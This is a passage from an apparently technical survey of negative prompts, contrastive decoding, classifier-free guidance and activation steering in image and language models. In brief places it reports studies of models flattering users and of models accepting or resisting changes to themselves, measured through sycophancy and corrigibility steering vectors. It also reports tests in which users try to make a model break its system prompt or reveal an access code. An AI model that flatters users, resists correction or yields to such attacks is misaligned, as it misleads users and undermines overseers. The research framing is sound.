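### How the rule affects what disappears

The Victorian gentleman example shows that what gets removed depends on the method as well as the model. Plain subtraction removes his moustache completely, while Perp-Neg leaves half of it. The denoiser, prompts and weights are the same in both cases, as are the predictions for any given noisy image. Seen separately, the two results could lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model separates gentlemen from moustaches. In this example it does, because the moustache has its own coordinate by construction.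 Half the moustache survives Perp-Neg because the projection preserves whatever lies along the positive prompt's direction, however the model stores it.

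## Negative prompts and contrastive decoding in language models

The image methods subtract noise predictions, which give the slope of a log-probability but not its value. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so we can calculate how a subtraction changes each probability. The two predictions can come from two models or from one model with two prompts.

### A large model minus a small one

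Searching for the most probable text tends to produce short, repetitive passages. Sampling tokens at random avoids the repetition, but the text can drift off topic. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) builds on the observation that small models have these faults more often than large ones. If a small model gives a token a much higher probability than a large model does, that is a reason to avoid the token.

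Their method runs a large model, the expert, and a small one, the amateur, on the same text. One pair was OPT-13B, with 13 billion parameters, and OPT-125M, with about a hundredth as many. The method first discards every token whose probability under the expert is less than a tenth of the expert's highest. It scores each remaining token by

log p_expert(token) − log p_amateur(token)

and adds up the scores along the text. A search keeps the five best partial texts at each step and extends them. In one example, the expert gave much of its probability to repeating "Hawaii" or "Honolulu" and only 0.1 to the correct continuation, "1961". The subtraction strongly favoured "1961".

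The first step, the plausibility cut-off, prevents two kinds of mistake. One is choosing a nonsensical token. In the same example, the expert gave "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion, but the amateur's was nearly 40,000 times smaller, so "NetMessage" had the highest score. The other is rejecting an obvious token. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its score is almost zero and worse tokens can beat it. The cut-off removes those tokens too, because none can reach a tenth of 99%.

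Li and colleagues had people compare continuations of news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories. The raters preferred contrastive decoding for coherence 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of this advantage may come from searching rather than sampling.

Later versions add a setting for the strength of the contrast. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) gives the probability of a token as proportional to

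p_expert^(1+α) × p_amateur^(−α)

which is the tilted distribution for one token, with w = 1 + α. The original score is the limit of a very large w, where only the difference between the two log-probabilities affects the ranking. That is why the original method depends so much on the cut-off.

### One model with two prompts

Li and colleagues also weakened the amateur by letting it read less of the prompt. If one model plays both roles, the text it reads is the only difference between the two predictions, and the method becomes classifier-free guidance. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied it to ordinary language models:

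log p̂(token) = log p(token | neg) + w [log p(token | pos) − log p(token | neg)]

A final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one. If there is no negative prompt, the second run leaves the prompt out. Unlike image generators, language models need no special training for this, because they train on limited stretches of text and so can already continue a passage without its beginning.

Suppose the text so far is "The man stroked his", and the negative prompt asks for a story about a bearded man. With made-up probabilities and w = 1.5, the weight of "beard" is 0.5^1.5 × 0.6^(−0.5), or about 0.46. The weights of "chin" and "cat" are about 0.52 and 0.16. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.14, gives the guided probabilities.

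| Token | Positive prompt | Negative prompt | Guided, w = 1.5 | Guided, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beard | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| chin | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| cat | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

"Chin" overtakes "beard", although "beard" is still likely at w = 1.5. "Cat" also becomes less likely, an off-target change that occurs because the negative prompt happened to favour it. At w = 7.5, the scale in the image examples, "chin" would have a probability above 99.9%.

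Now add a fourth token, "gearbox", with a probability of 0.001 under the positive prompt and 0.000001 under the negative one. (The other probabilities must shrink very slightly to make room.) At w = 1.5, its share rises from 0.1% to 2.7%. At w = 3, its weight is

0.001³ / 0.000001² = 1,000

while the other three weights add up to about 3. The program would then write "The man stroked his gearbox" 99.7% of the time. A model has little reason to estimate such tiny probabilities accurately, but the formula depends on their ratio. The plausibility cut-off would require a probability of at least 0.05 here, a tenth of the 0.5 for "beard", so it removes "gearbox" and leaves the other three as in the table.

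For images, a narrow negative prompt can leave the tilted distribution without a finite total. This can't happen when a language model chooses a single token, because the vocabulary is finite and softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. But the tilted distribution may still put almost all of its probability on nonsensical tokens.

### How much the cut-off does by itself

The cut-off also changes the text when nothing is subtracted, because it stops the program from drawing unlikely tokens. If a study adds contrast and a cut-off together, an apparent benefit of the contrast may therefore come from the cut-off.

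Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, separated the two in models that describe photographs, which often mention objects that aren't in the picture. One remedy, visual contrastive decoding, uses the same model as expert and amateur but adds noise to the amateur's photograph. The noise is meant to make the amateur rely on guesses about what usually appears in such scenes, so that the subtraction removes them. The table gives the percentage of captions that mentioned an absent object, over 500 photographs.

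| How the program chose tokens | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Random draw, contrast and cut-off | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Random draw, cut-off only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Most probable token every time | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The cut-off alone did better than the cut-off with the contrast on all three models, and taking the most probable token did better still. Another contrastive method, which gives the amateur only the least informative parts of the photograph, beat the cut-off alone on LLaVA (51.8%) but not on the other two. Replacing the contrast with random numbers of similar size did not hurt performance on LLaVA, the only model on which the researchers tried it.

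They found a likely reason by training simple classifiers on LLaVA's activations during yes-or-no questions about objects. Even with the amateur's degraded input, the activations in both the expert's and the amateur's runs indicated whether an object was present, so this information largely cancelled in the subtraction. The finding doesn't necessarily apply to Li and colleagues' method, where the amateur is a separate, much smaller model, but it shows that a contrastive method needs to be compared with the cut-off alone.

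### Variants of the same formula

DExperts, which Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021 to reduce toxic language, is older than both methods. It combines the logits of three models:

base + α (expert − anti-expert)

The expert has had extra training on acceptable text and the anti-expert on toxic text. This method has the same structure as the image formula with three predictions.

Context-aware decoding, from Shi and colleagues, is meant to make a model rely on a document instead of what it learned in training. It takes the model's prediction given the document and the question, and subtracts its prediction given the question alone. If the document gives a new capital for a country, the old capital is likely under both predictions but the new one only under the first, so the subtraction favours the new one. This is classifier-free guidance applied to text, with the document as the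 prompt.

| Method | Moves towards | Moves away from |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Large model | Small model |
| Guidance for text | Model with the prompt | Same model without it, or with a negative prompt |
| Context-aware decoding | Model with document and question | Same model with the question only |
| DExperts | Model trained on acceptable text | Model trained on toxic text |

*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) treats all four as one family. Newer members differ mostly in where they get the second prediction. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) compares four sources, including an intermediate layer of the same model. In *Multi-Amateur Contrastive Decoding for Text Generation*, Sen, Dasgupta and Waghela (2025) subtract the predictions of several amateurs at once, with each amateur meant to represent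 a different fault. Researchers have also probed models for biases by contrasting prompts.

### Early results and tests on system prompts

In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on models that are now old. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a guidance scale of 1.5 raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B from 73.6% to 81.3%. PaLM-540B, which has nearly 80 times as many parameters, scored 77.9%. They describe the gains as consistent on all but two of their nine tests, but in their results all four LLaMA models also got worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Emphasising the prompt seems to help most when the answer depends on all of it.

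The best-known result with a negative prompt comes from Sanchez, Spangher and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*. They edited the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) of a chatbot, GPT4All-J, changing "an appropriate response" to "a sad response", for example, and used the original wording as the negative prompt. The two prompts are otherwise the same, so the subtraction isolates the effect of the change. They tried 25 system prompts with 46 user messages and collected 611 votes from 71 people. At w = 3, 75% preferred the guided answer for following the system prompt. The vote was nearly even on relevance to the user's message, with 52% preferring the guided answer.

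Outside this experiment, the best scales were mostly below 2. Higher scales made answers to arithmetic problems worse. In programming tests, guidance slightly raised the chance that a single attempt would work, but usually lowered the chance that at least one of 100 would, because the attempts became less varied. Guidance also requires running the model twice for each token. On five of nine tasks, there was no significant difference between a guided model and an unguided one twice its size, which takes about as much computation to run.

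A more demanding test of obedience to system prompts came from Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025). They guided Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the same conversation without its system prompt as the negative prompt, and added the plausibility cut-off at a tenth. Their five tests were:

- 239 handwritten messages, many of which conflict with the system prompt;
- 504 conversations full of examples of an unrelated task, such as translation;
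- games and security tasks in which the user tries to get the model to break the rules;
- attacks that players of an online game wrote to extract an access code or get past it;
- precise instructions about the form of the answer.

GPT-4o judged the first two and agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample. The researchers also tested a version of the model they had trained further on good and bad examples of following system prompts. The table gives the percentage of cases passed. For the rules test, it gives the result for the better of two negative prompts.

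| Test | Original, w = 1 | Original, w = 1.5 | Trained further, w = 1 | Trained further, w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten messages | 51.9 | 54.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Distracting examples | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| Rules | 62.3 | 63.5 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
| Access code | 55.4 | 59.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Form of the answer | 66.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

Guidance clearly helped the original model with distracting examples and with the form of the answer. The other three gains are small enough to be due to chance. The gain on the rules test looks larger in Mu and colleagues' summary table (54.9% to 64.0%), but the unguided score there comes from a different set of runs. In the runs where only w varied, the gain was at most 1.7 points.

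The gain with distracting examples is large because both prompts contain the examples, so the subtraction cancels much of their influence, while the system prompt appears in only one and gets the full multiplier. Further training improved every score more than guidance did, and adding guidance after that training helped little.

Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance may amplify internal mechanisms that already give system prompts priority. This is possible, but guidance could produce the same scores without such a mechanism, as long as adding the system prompt shifts the logits towards obedient answers. That shift could happen in a different way for each instruction. Because guidance works on the logits, after the last layer, its success doesn't identify any mechanism in the activations.

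### How text differs from images

For a single token, guidance produces the tilted distribution exactly. For a whole text it doesn't, although Sanchez and colleagues' derivation treats the two as equivalent. The difference comes from the rescaling. Call the sum of the weights before rescaling Z, which was 1.14 in the example with "beard". Each token has its own Z, which depends on the text before it, so the probability of a whole text is

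p(text | pos)^w × p(text | neg)^(1−w) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … )

Suppose both prompts make "Yes" and "No" equally likely as the first token and agree completely on what follows "Yes". After "No", the positive prompt gives two possible tokens 50% each, while the negative prompt gives them 90% and 10%. At w = 2, Z is 1 except after "No", where it is

0.5² / 0.9 + 0.5² / 0.1 = 2.78

Reweighting whole texts would make "No" 2.78 times as likely as "Yes", giving it a probability of 74%. Token-by-token guidance leaves it at 50%, because the first token has the same probabilities under both prompts and the program cannot take into account what comes later.

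For w above 1, Z is 1 if the two predictions agree and larger if they differ. Token-by-token guidance is therefore less likely than the whole-text tilt to produce texts where the two predictions differed greatly along the way. The extra factor in Jiang and Ma's formula for images has the same effect.

A second difference is that the program cannot revise a token once it has written it. In an image run, later steps can repair a patch that the subtraction pushed the wrong way early on. If a language model writes "beard" despite the negative prompt, the word stays, and both runs take it as input when predicting the next token. Guidance may then only steer the rest of the sentence away from beards. This limitation comes from generating tokens in sequence, so it isn't specific to text. *Progress by Pieces* (2025) describes how some image and music generators also produce one token at a time, with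 the same guidance formula applied to their logits.

Language models have the advantage of giving token probabilities directly. Dynamic negative guidance for images has to estimate how well a picture fits the negative prompt from the path of the sampler. With a language model, the program can compare how well the text so far fits the two prompts by adding up log p(token | pos) − log p(token | neg) over its tokens. In the example, writing "chin" triples the ratio of the text's probability under the positive prompt to its probability under the negative one. The sum is exact for the model's probabilities, though these may be poor estimates of how people write.

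### Language models that fill in blanks

Some newer language models use masked diffusion, which starts with a row of blanks and fills in a few at a time, in any order. Guidance combines two sets of logits for each blank, as it does for the next token in an ordinary model. He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, proved that this produces the tilted distribution for a text of one token but generally not for a text of two. Their proof assumes perfect predictions, so better training wouldn't remove the difference between the model's output distribution and the tilted one.

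Guidance matters early in these models too. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) tested one called LLaDA at w = 3 on 13 kinds of task, including using given keywords and writing to a set length, with 200 prompts for each. In every task, some prompts succeeded without guidance, some needed it, some were harmed by it and some failed either way. They then looked for the earliest point at which they could switch guidance off without lowering a prompt's success rate by more than a small margin. For many prompts they found none in the range they tested. For the rest, the typical point came between 16% and 42% of the way through, depending on the task, often with most of the text still blank. Late guidance did harm in the task of writing with a given sentiment, where switching it off at these points raised the success rate from 66.6% to 70.8%.

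This doesn't conflict with the finding that negative prompts for images work best in the middle of the run, because Zhou and colleagues used guidance to add a property, not to remove one. They also let the model revise failed texts by blanking out a few tokens and resuming guidance, which raised success rates by 15 to 18 percentage points at the earlier of two stages they tried.

*Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* (2026) compares guidance away from a prompt with a rule that subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms:

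p = p_neutral − λ (p_neg − p_neutral)

Here p_neutral comes from a prompt that doesn't mention the unwanted thing. Rearranging gives (1 + λ) p_neutral − λ p_neg, the same form as the target of Signed Rectified Flow for images. The rule cannot raise a token above 1 + λ times its neutral probability. At λ = 2, the equivalent of w = 3, "gearbox" could rise from 0.1% to at most 0.3% before any rescaling, so a cut-off is less necessary. But the rule can give negative probabilities when the negative prompt makes a token much more likely than the neutral prompt does, and a program has to prevent or correct them.

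### Use in 2026

Two widely used open-source libraries, Hugging Face's library and llama.cpp, added guidance for text after Sanchez and colleagues' work. But Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2026) write in *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* that guidance is standard in image generation but not widely adopted for large language models, and that it doesn't reliably improve models that read both images and text. A model trained to follow instructions also has no natural empty prompt, because its input is always meant to include an instruction. The best negative prompt they tried was the original question with an added request for a wrong answer.

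The contrast between two predictions can also be used in training. One method measures how far the predictions differ at each token of an answer, and gives the tokens with the largest differences more weight when rewarding or penalising the answer. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* generates text by contrasting a model before and after its instruction training, then trains other models on that text. Both methods need the second prediction only while preparing the model, so the finished model runs once per token.

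## Activation steering compared with guidance

Guidance runs a model twice and combines the two outputs. Activation steering runs it once and adds a precomputed vector to the activations partway through. The remaining layers process the altered activations, so the output changes even though the weights stay the same.

### Making a steering vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced activation addition, which needs only two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". A program pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, runs the model on each and records the activations entering one chosen layer. The steering vector is the difference:

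v = h("Love") − h("Hate")

When the model processes the user's prompt, the program adds c × v at the same layer, where c sets the strength. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model wrote a declaration of love. With "weddings" and a blank as the pair, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words at the best layer, compared with about 2% without steering. Adding the vector at later layers strengthened the effect up to layer 6 and weakened it after that.

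A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averages over many pairs. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question, with "A" as the answer in one copy and "B" in the other. One answer shows the behaviour of interest, such as flattering the user, and the other shows its opposite. The method records the activations at the answer letter, takes the difference within each pair and averages the differences to get the steering vector. It then adds a multiple of this vector at every position after the user's prompt.

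Panickssery and colleagues tested steering vectors for seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat. In the 13-billion-parameter version, adding the vector for corrigibility (here, accepting changes to itself) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 57% to 83%, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 45%. Using a system prompt to ask for corrigibility gave 79%, and adding the vector as well raised this to 93%. Adding the sycophancy vector, however, slightly reduced sycophantic answers, from 63% to 60%. Large multipliers made the model's free-form answers worse, so the researchers used only a limited range.

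### Variation between inputs

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a common measure of steerability. For each question in a test set, the logit of the other answer is subtracted from the logit of the wanted answer, and the differences are averaged. Steerability is the slope of that average as the steering multiplier increases. A positive slope means that steering works on average, but it can still move many individual questions the wrong way.

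*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of writing the contrasting prompts, using 250 examples to make each steering vector and 500 to test it. All of them shifted answers in the wanted direction on average, but 29% to 43% of the test examples shifted towards the unwanted answer. On the six datasets where steering worked worst, about half did. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that datasets that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in others too, so the problem doesn't come only from quirks of one network.

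Averaging is part of the explanation. The mean of the differences within the pairs describes each difference fairly well when they all point roughly the same way, but when they point in many directions, it is short and describes none of them. The 2025 study found that agreement between the differences predicted both the size of the effect and the share of reversed examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that on the more steerable datasets, vectors made from small random samples quickly came to resemble the one made from all 500 examples.

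The choice of activations also matters. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varied only the source of the activations and found that the best vectors came from positions where the model was about to produce the behaviour, not simply from text that already contained it. Irrelevant differences between the examples can also weaken steering. When *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deliberately mixed a difference of topic into the training data, the effect of ordinary steering fell by 46%, compared with 12% for a version that first removed directions shared with other concepts.

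### Steering against prompting

Anyone who can steer a model can also ask it for what they want. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how much steering adds, using 500 concepts and two small models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that expresses the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero.

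Wu and colleagues also used the same methods to detect whether a text contains a concept. The detection score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
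| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Prompting steered far better than any of the vectors. Strengthening a vector made answers less relevant for every method. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly defend sparse autoencoders. They found that sparse autoencoders came close to a standard form of fine-tuning on the same benchmark when a supervised procedure was used to choose and label the features.

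Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared prompting with fixed-vector steering in *Steer Like the LLM*. They ran a model on the same answer with and without an instruction such as "be sycophantic" in the prompt, and measured the difference in activations at each token. The instruction changed the activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token. They then trained a steering method to imitate the prompt's changes by estimating a separate strength for each token.

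Applied at every layer, this method beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 to 0.731 with the 2B model and 1.120 to 1.075 with the 9B model. Most of its improvement over the simplest vectors came from training vectors to imitate prompting and applying them at every layer, rather than from varying their strength. On the 2B model, a mean difference at one layer scored 0.178, while fixed vectors trained this way at every layer scored 0.783. For formatting instructions, such as a required number of sections, prompting did better on three of four models.

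A wider comparison is less favourable to steering. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, including effects on knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage elsewhere. These are the changes relative to the unsteered 2B model, on the same scale of 0 to 2:

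| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Mean difference, one layer | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Strength varied by token, every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

These figures are for English. When Yang and colleagues applied the same mean-difference vectors to prompts in four other languages, the gain in concept stayed at 0.31, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, to 0.58. Prompting lost almost no fluency in English or the other languages. However, the strength of steering can be adjusted continuously, and some methods reach stronger effects than a prompt can. The effect can also last through a long conversation. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, the version without the irrelevant directions matched a system prompt over several turns, while other steering methods drifted.

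### Persona vectors

In 2025, Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are mean differences for character traits, made automatically from a written description of each trait. For each trait, the procedure produces 20 training questions, five instructions that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. The model answers the questions under each instruction, and a judge discards answers that don't follow the instruction. The vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two main uses. Engineers can monitor a trait by measuring how far the activations extend along its vector, or suppress the trait by subtracting the vector from them.

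Suppressing a trait by subtracting its vector is the closest thing in language models to a negative prompt for personality, and it has similar side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested this on several models with vectors for unwanted traits. The unsteered models showed the traits in only 4% to 34% of answers, so there was little to suppress. After subtraction, the traits appeared in fewer than 6% of answers. Coherence generally stayed above 89%, but it fell to 40% when the hallucination vector was subtracted from a Llama model.

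The same study examined preventative steering, which adds the vector while a model trains on bad examples, so that the weights need to change less to produce the trait. Without this steering, training raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. Preventative steering kept the answers coherent but prevented only part of the increase. It also changed how the models responded to harmful requests, mostly for the better, though sycophancy in a Llama model was an exception. Each result comes from a single run.

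*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors as probes and found that some traits were already the model's default, some responded to steering, and others yielded no usable vector under the standard procedure. A vector from a related fine-tuned model could still bring out a trait of this last kind, so failure to extract a vector is weak evidence that the model has no such direction. Even when extraction succeeds, the vector is a summary of the model's representations and not a complete account of the mechanism, according to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026).

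### Guidance as steering at the last layer

Guidance for text is equivalent to activation steering at the last hidden layer, because the logits are linear in that layer. Sanchez and colleagues chose to apply guidance to logits partly because of this linearity.

Write h for the last activation after its final rescaling, and U for the unembedding matrix. The logits are Uh. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token. Putting this into the guidance formula gives

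log p̂ = U h_neg + w (U h_pos − U h_neg) + constant

log p̂ = U [h_neg + w (h_pos − h_neg)] + constant

Softmax ignores the constant. Guidance therefore gives the same probabilities as a single unembedding of the activation in square brackets, which we can also write as

h_pos + (w − 1)(h_pos − h_neg)

This is activation steering that starts from the run with the positive prompt and adds the vector h_pos − h_neg, multiplied by w − 1. This is still true if the output layer adds a fixed bias, because w and 1 − w add up to one.

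In the example "The man stroked his", suppose the activation has two entries, the logits of "beard" and "chin" relative to "cat". The positive prompt's probabilities of 50% for "beard", 30% for "chin" and 20% for "cat" give the activation (0.92, 0.41), and the negative prompt's 60%, 10% and 30% give (0.69, −1.10). The steering vector is the difference, (0.22, 1.50). At w = 3, the program adds this vector twice to the positive prompt's activation and gets (1.36, 3.41). Softmax turns this into 11%, 86% and 3%, the same probabilities that guidance gave earlier.

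The equality depends on combining the activations after the final rescaling, which sets their length. Suppose both rescaled activations have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. At w = 3, the combined activation has length

√(3² + 2² − 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.9) = 1.48

If the program shrank the vector back to length 1, all the logits would be about a third smaller and the probabilities less extreme. The equality also fails in models that apply a nonlinear function to the logits, as Gemma 2 does to keep them within limits. It doesn't hold for contrastive decoding with a large and a small model, because their activations have different lengths and go through different unembedding matrices. Steering also has no equivalent of the plausibility cut-off.

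Guidance computes a new vector for every token, whereas ordinary steering adds a fixed one. If both prompts lead to the same prediction for the next word, the guidance vector is zero and nothing changes. A fixed vector of (0.22, 1.50), added twice, would still multiply the odds of "chin" against "cat" by 20, even in the middle of a sentence about something else.

The two methods also act at different layers. Only the unembedding comes after guidance, while a vector added in the middle of the network passes through many more layers, and their response depends on the text. Heyman and Vandeputte compared steered activations in Llama 3.2 3B with those that a prompt for sycophancy produced. On their scale, a perfect imitation of the prompt's effect has an error of 0 and an unsteered run has an error of 1. Vectors added at a single layer had an error above 1 at that layer, so they imitated the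 prompt's effect less well than an unsteered run did. The error dropped below 1 in later layers, which had partly turned a crude change into something more like the network's normal response to an instruction.

Their way of describing prompts also lets us treat all three techniques as adding a vector to the activations of a run without the instruction. For prompting and guidance, the vector is the last activation of the run with the instruction minus that of the run without it. Adding this difference once gives ordinary prompting, and adding it w times gives guidance with the uninstructed run as the negative. Fixed-vector steering replaces the difference with an average from other texts, usually at an earlier layer.

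Some methods fall between activation steering and guidance. *Nudging Hidden States* (2026), on models that answer questions about audio, runs each question with two prompts and makes a new vector from the model's last few layers. The vector is specific to that question, as in guidance, but the method doesn't recompute it for each word of the answer.

### The same link in image generators

The derivation carries over to a denoiser if its last operation is linear. Stable Diffusion's U-Net ends with a convolution, which computes weighted sums of neighbouring values, so mixing the activations just before it has the same effect as mixing the noise predictions. Diffusion transformers usually end with a linear layer too, but many first rescale and shift the activations by amounts that depend on the noise level and sometimes the prompt, so the mixing has to happen after that. The equality holds for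 one denoising step. At the next step, both runs start from the new image and produce a new difference.

Fixed steering vectors also work differently from guidance across the denoising steps. *SHIFT* (2026) makes steering vectors for image transformers from pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". It computes the vectors at the first denoising step and reuses them at all later steps. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) uses activation steering only at middle and low noise. At high noise, it imitates guidance with simple statistics of each image class.

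Researchers can also combine activation steering with guidance, which then rescales the steering vector's effect. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) uses separate vectors for the run with the prompt and the run with the empty prompt, and points out that guidance multiplies a change in the prompted prediction by w and a change in the empty-prompt prediction by 1 − w. Suppose a vector adds the same amount of moustache to either prediction. At w = 4.5, adding the vector only to the prompted run multiplies its effect by 4.5. Adding it only to the empty-prompt run multiplies its effect by −3.5, which pushes the image away from moustaches much as a negative prompt does. Adding it to both runs leaves its effect unchanged, since 4.5 − 3.5 = 1.

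### Comparing the methods

| | Negative prompt for images | Contrastive decoding | Activation steering with a fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it subtracts | The noise prediction for the unwanted text | Log-probabilities from a weaker model or another prompt | Average activations on contrasting examples |
| Where | At the denoiser's output, at each step | At the language model's output, for each token | Inside the network, at one or more chosen layers |
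| Adapts to context | Yes, through the current noisy image | Yes, through the text so far | No, although the later layers' response varies |
| Access needed | Noise predictions and control of the sampler | Log-probabilities and control of token choice | Reading and changing activations |
| How it fails | Changes other parts of the picture, removes what the prompts share, or acts too late | Promotes implausible tokens, or adds nothing to the cut-off | Moves some inputs the wrong way, and harms fluency or relevance |
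| What success shows about the inside | The two prompts lead to usefully different predictions | The two models or prompts lead to usefully different predictions | Adding this direction at this layer is enough to change the output |

Steering is faster, because it needs only one run per token once the vector exists. Direct comparisons of results are scarce, but Turner and colleagues give one for OPT, an older language model, on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Average toxicity was 0.134 without intervention, 0.122 with the better of two contrastive methods and 0.112 with activation addition. The contrastive text was also much less fluent, with a disfluency score of 56.6, compared with 13.8 for activation addition. Turner and colleagues took the contrastive figures from an earlier paper, though. That paper reported a disfluency score of 54.3 even for plain prompting, while the unsteered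 model scored only 8.9 in Turner and colleagues' own test. Much of the difference in fluency may therefore come from how the two groups generated or scored the text.

### A direction that works may not be one the model uses

Activation steering appears to offer better evidence about a model's concepts than a negative prompt does, because it changes the model's activations. If adding a "beard" vector in a middle layer makes a model write about beards, some path from that layer to the output must respond to the vector. Negative prompting only contrasts the model's outputs, so it can't show this. The steering result shows that adding the vector is enough to change the model's behaviour, but not whether the model uses that direction when it isn't being steered.

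Suppose a model's preference for "beard" over "chin" depends on u + r, where u and r are two entries of an activation. The model sets u to 1 in stories about bearded men and to 0 in other stories, while r is 0 in every ordinary run. Adding 1 to r has the same effect on the preference as adding 1 to u, but only u carries information about beards. Taking the difference in mean activations between the two kinds of story would give a vector along u, because r never varies. Training a vector to produce the right output could equally give one along r, or a mixture of the two.

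Such cases can also mislead activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes two kinds of direction. A disconnected direction varies with the concept but has no effect on later layers. A dormant direction could affect later layers but hardly varies in ordinary runs. Patching along a diagonal between them transfers the variation from the disconnected direction into the dormant one, and the output changes as if the researcher had located the concept. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an experiment on a real model in which patching along one direction in a feed-forward layer's hidden activations, before the layer's output matrix, reduced a logit difference by 46.7%. Patching the whole layer increased the difference slightly, by 8%.

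Taking a difference of means removes whatever stays constant across the examples, but the resulting vector can still capture the wrong thing that varies. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, made vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then kept the vectors but changed the letters, so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". The vectors still favoured the old letters, by 3.0 units of log-probability compared with 4.6 originally, while their effect on the intended meanings fell from 4.6 to −0.3. A vector that seemed to steer the model towards "expected" was therefore largely steering it towards the letter C. The original test couldn't have shown this, because it used the same letters for the same meanings. Varying the letters while making the vector should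 reduce the problem. On another dataset of social judgements, the vectors mostly followed the meaning.

Even a vector that changes the right behaviour may be one of many. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the approximate effect of a small vector v on the logits,

change in logits ≈ α J v

where α is the strength and J is a matrix of how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the activation. If some other vector n has Jn = 0, then v and v + n have the same effect, and behaviour can't show which one corresponds to the concept. J depends on the text, however, so n would have to make no difference for every prompt, and the proof holds only while the approximation does.

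Their experiments covered five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in two models. Two methods of making a steering vector gave directions with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet the steered texts got similar trait scores. This fits the theory, but the scores would also be similar if both vectors did very little. The −0.54 case is especially suspicious, because vectors pointing in roughly opposite directions should push sentiment in opposite directions if either had much effect.

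The meaning of a steering vector can also depend on the activation it is added to. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) points out that adding the same vector may strengthen one feature in some activations and weaken an opposing feature in others. A description such as "the beard direction" may therefore be accurate for only some texts.

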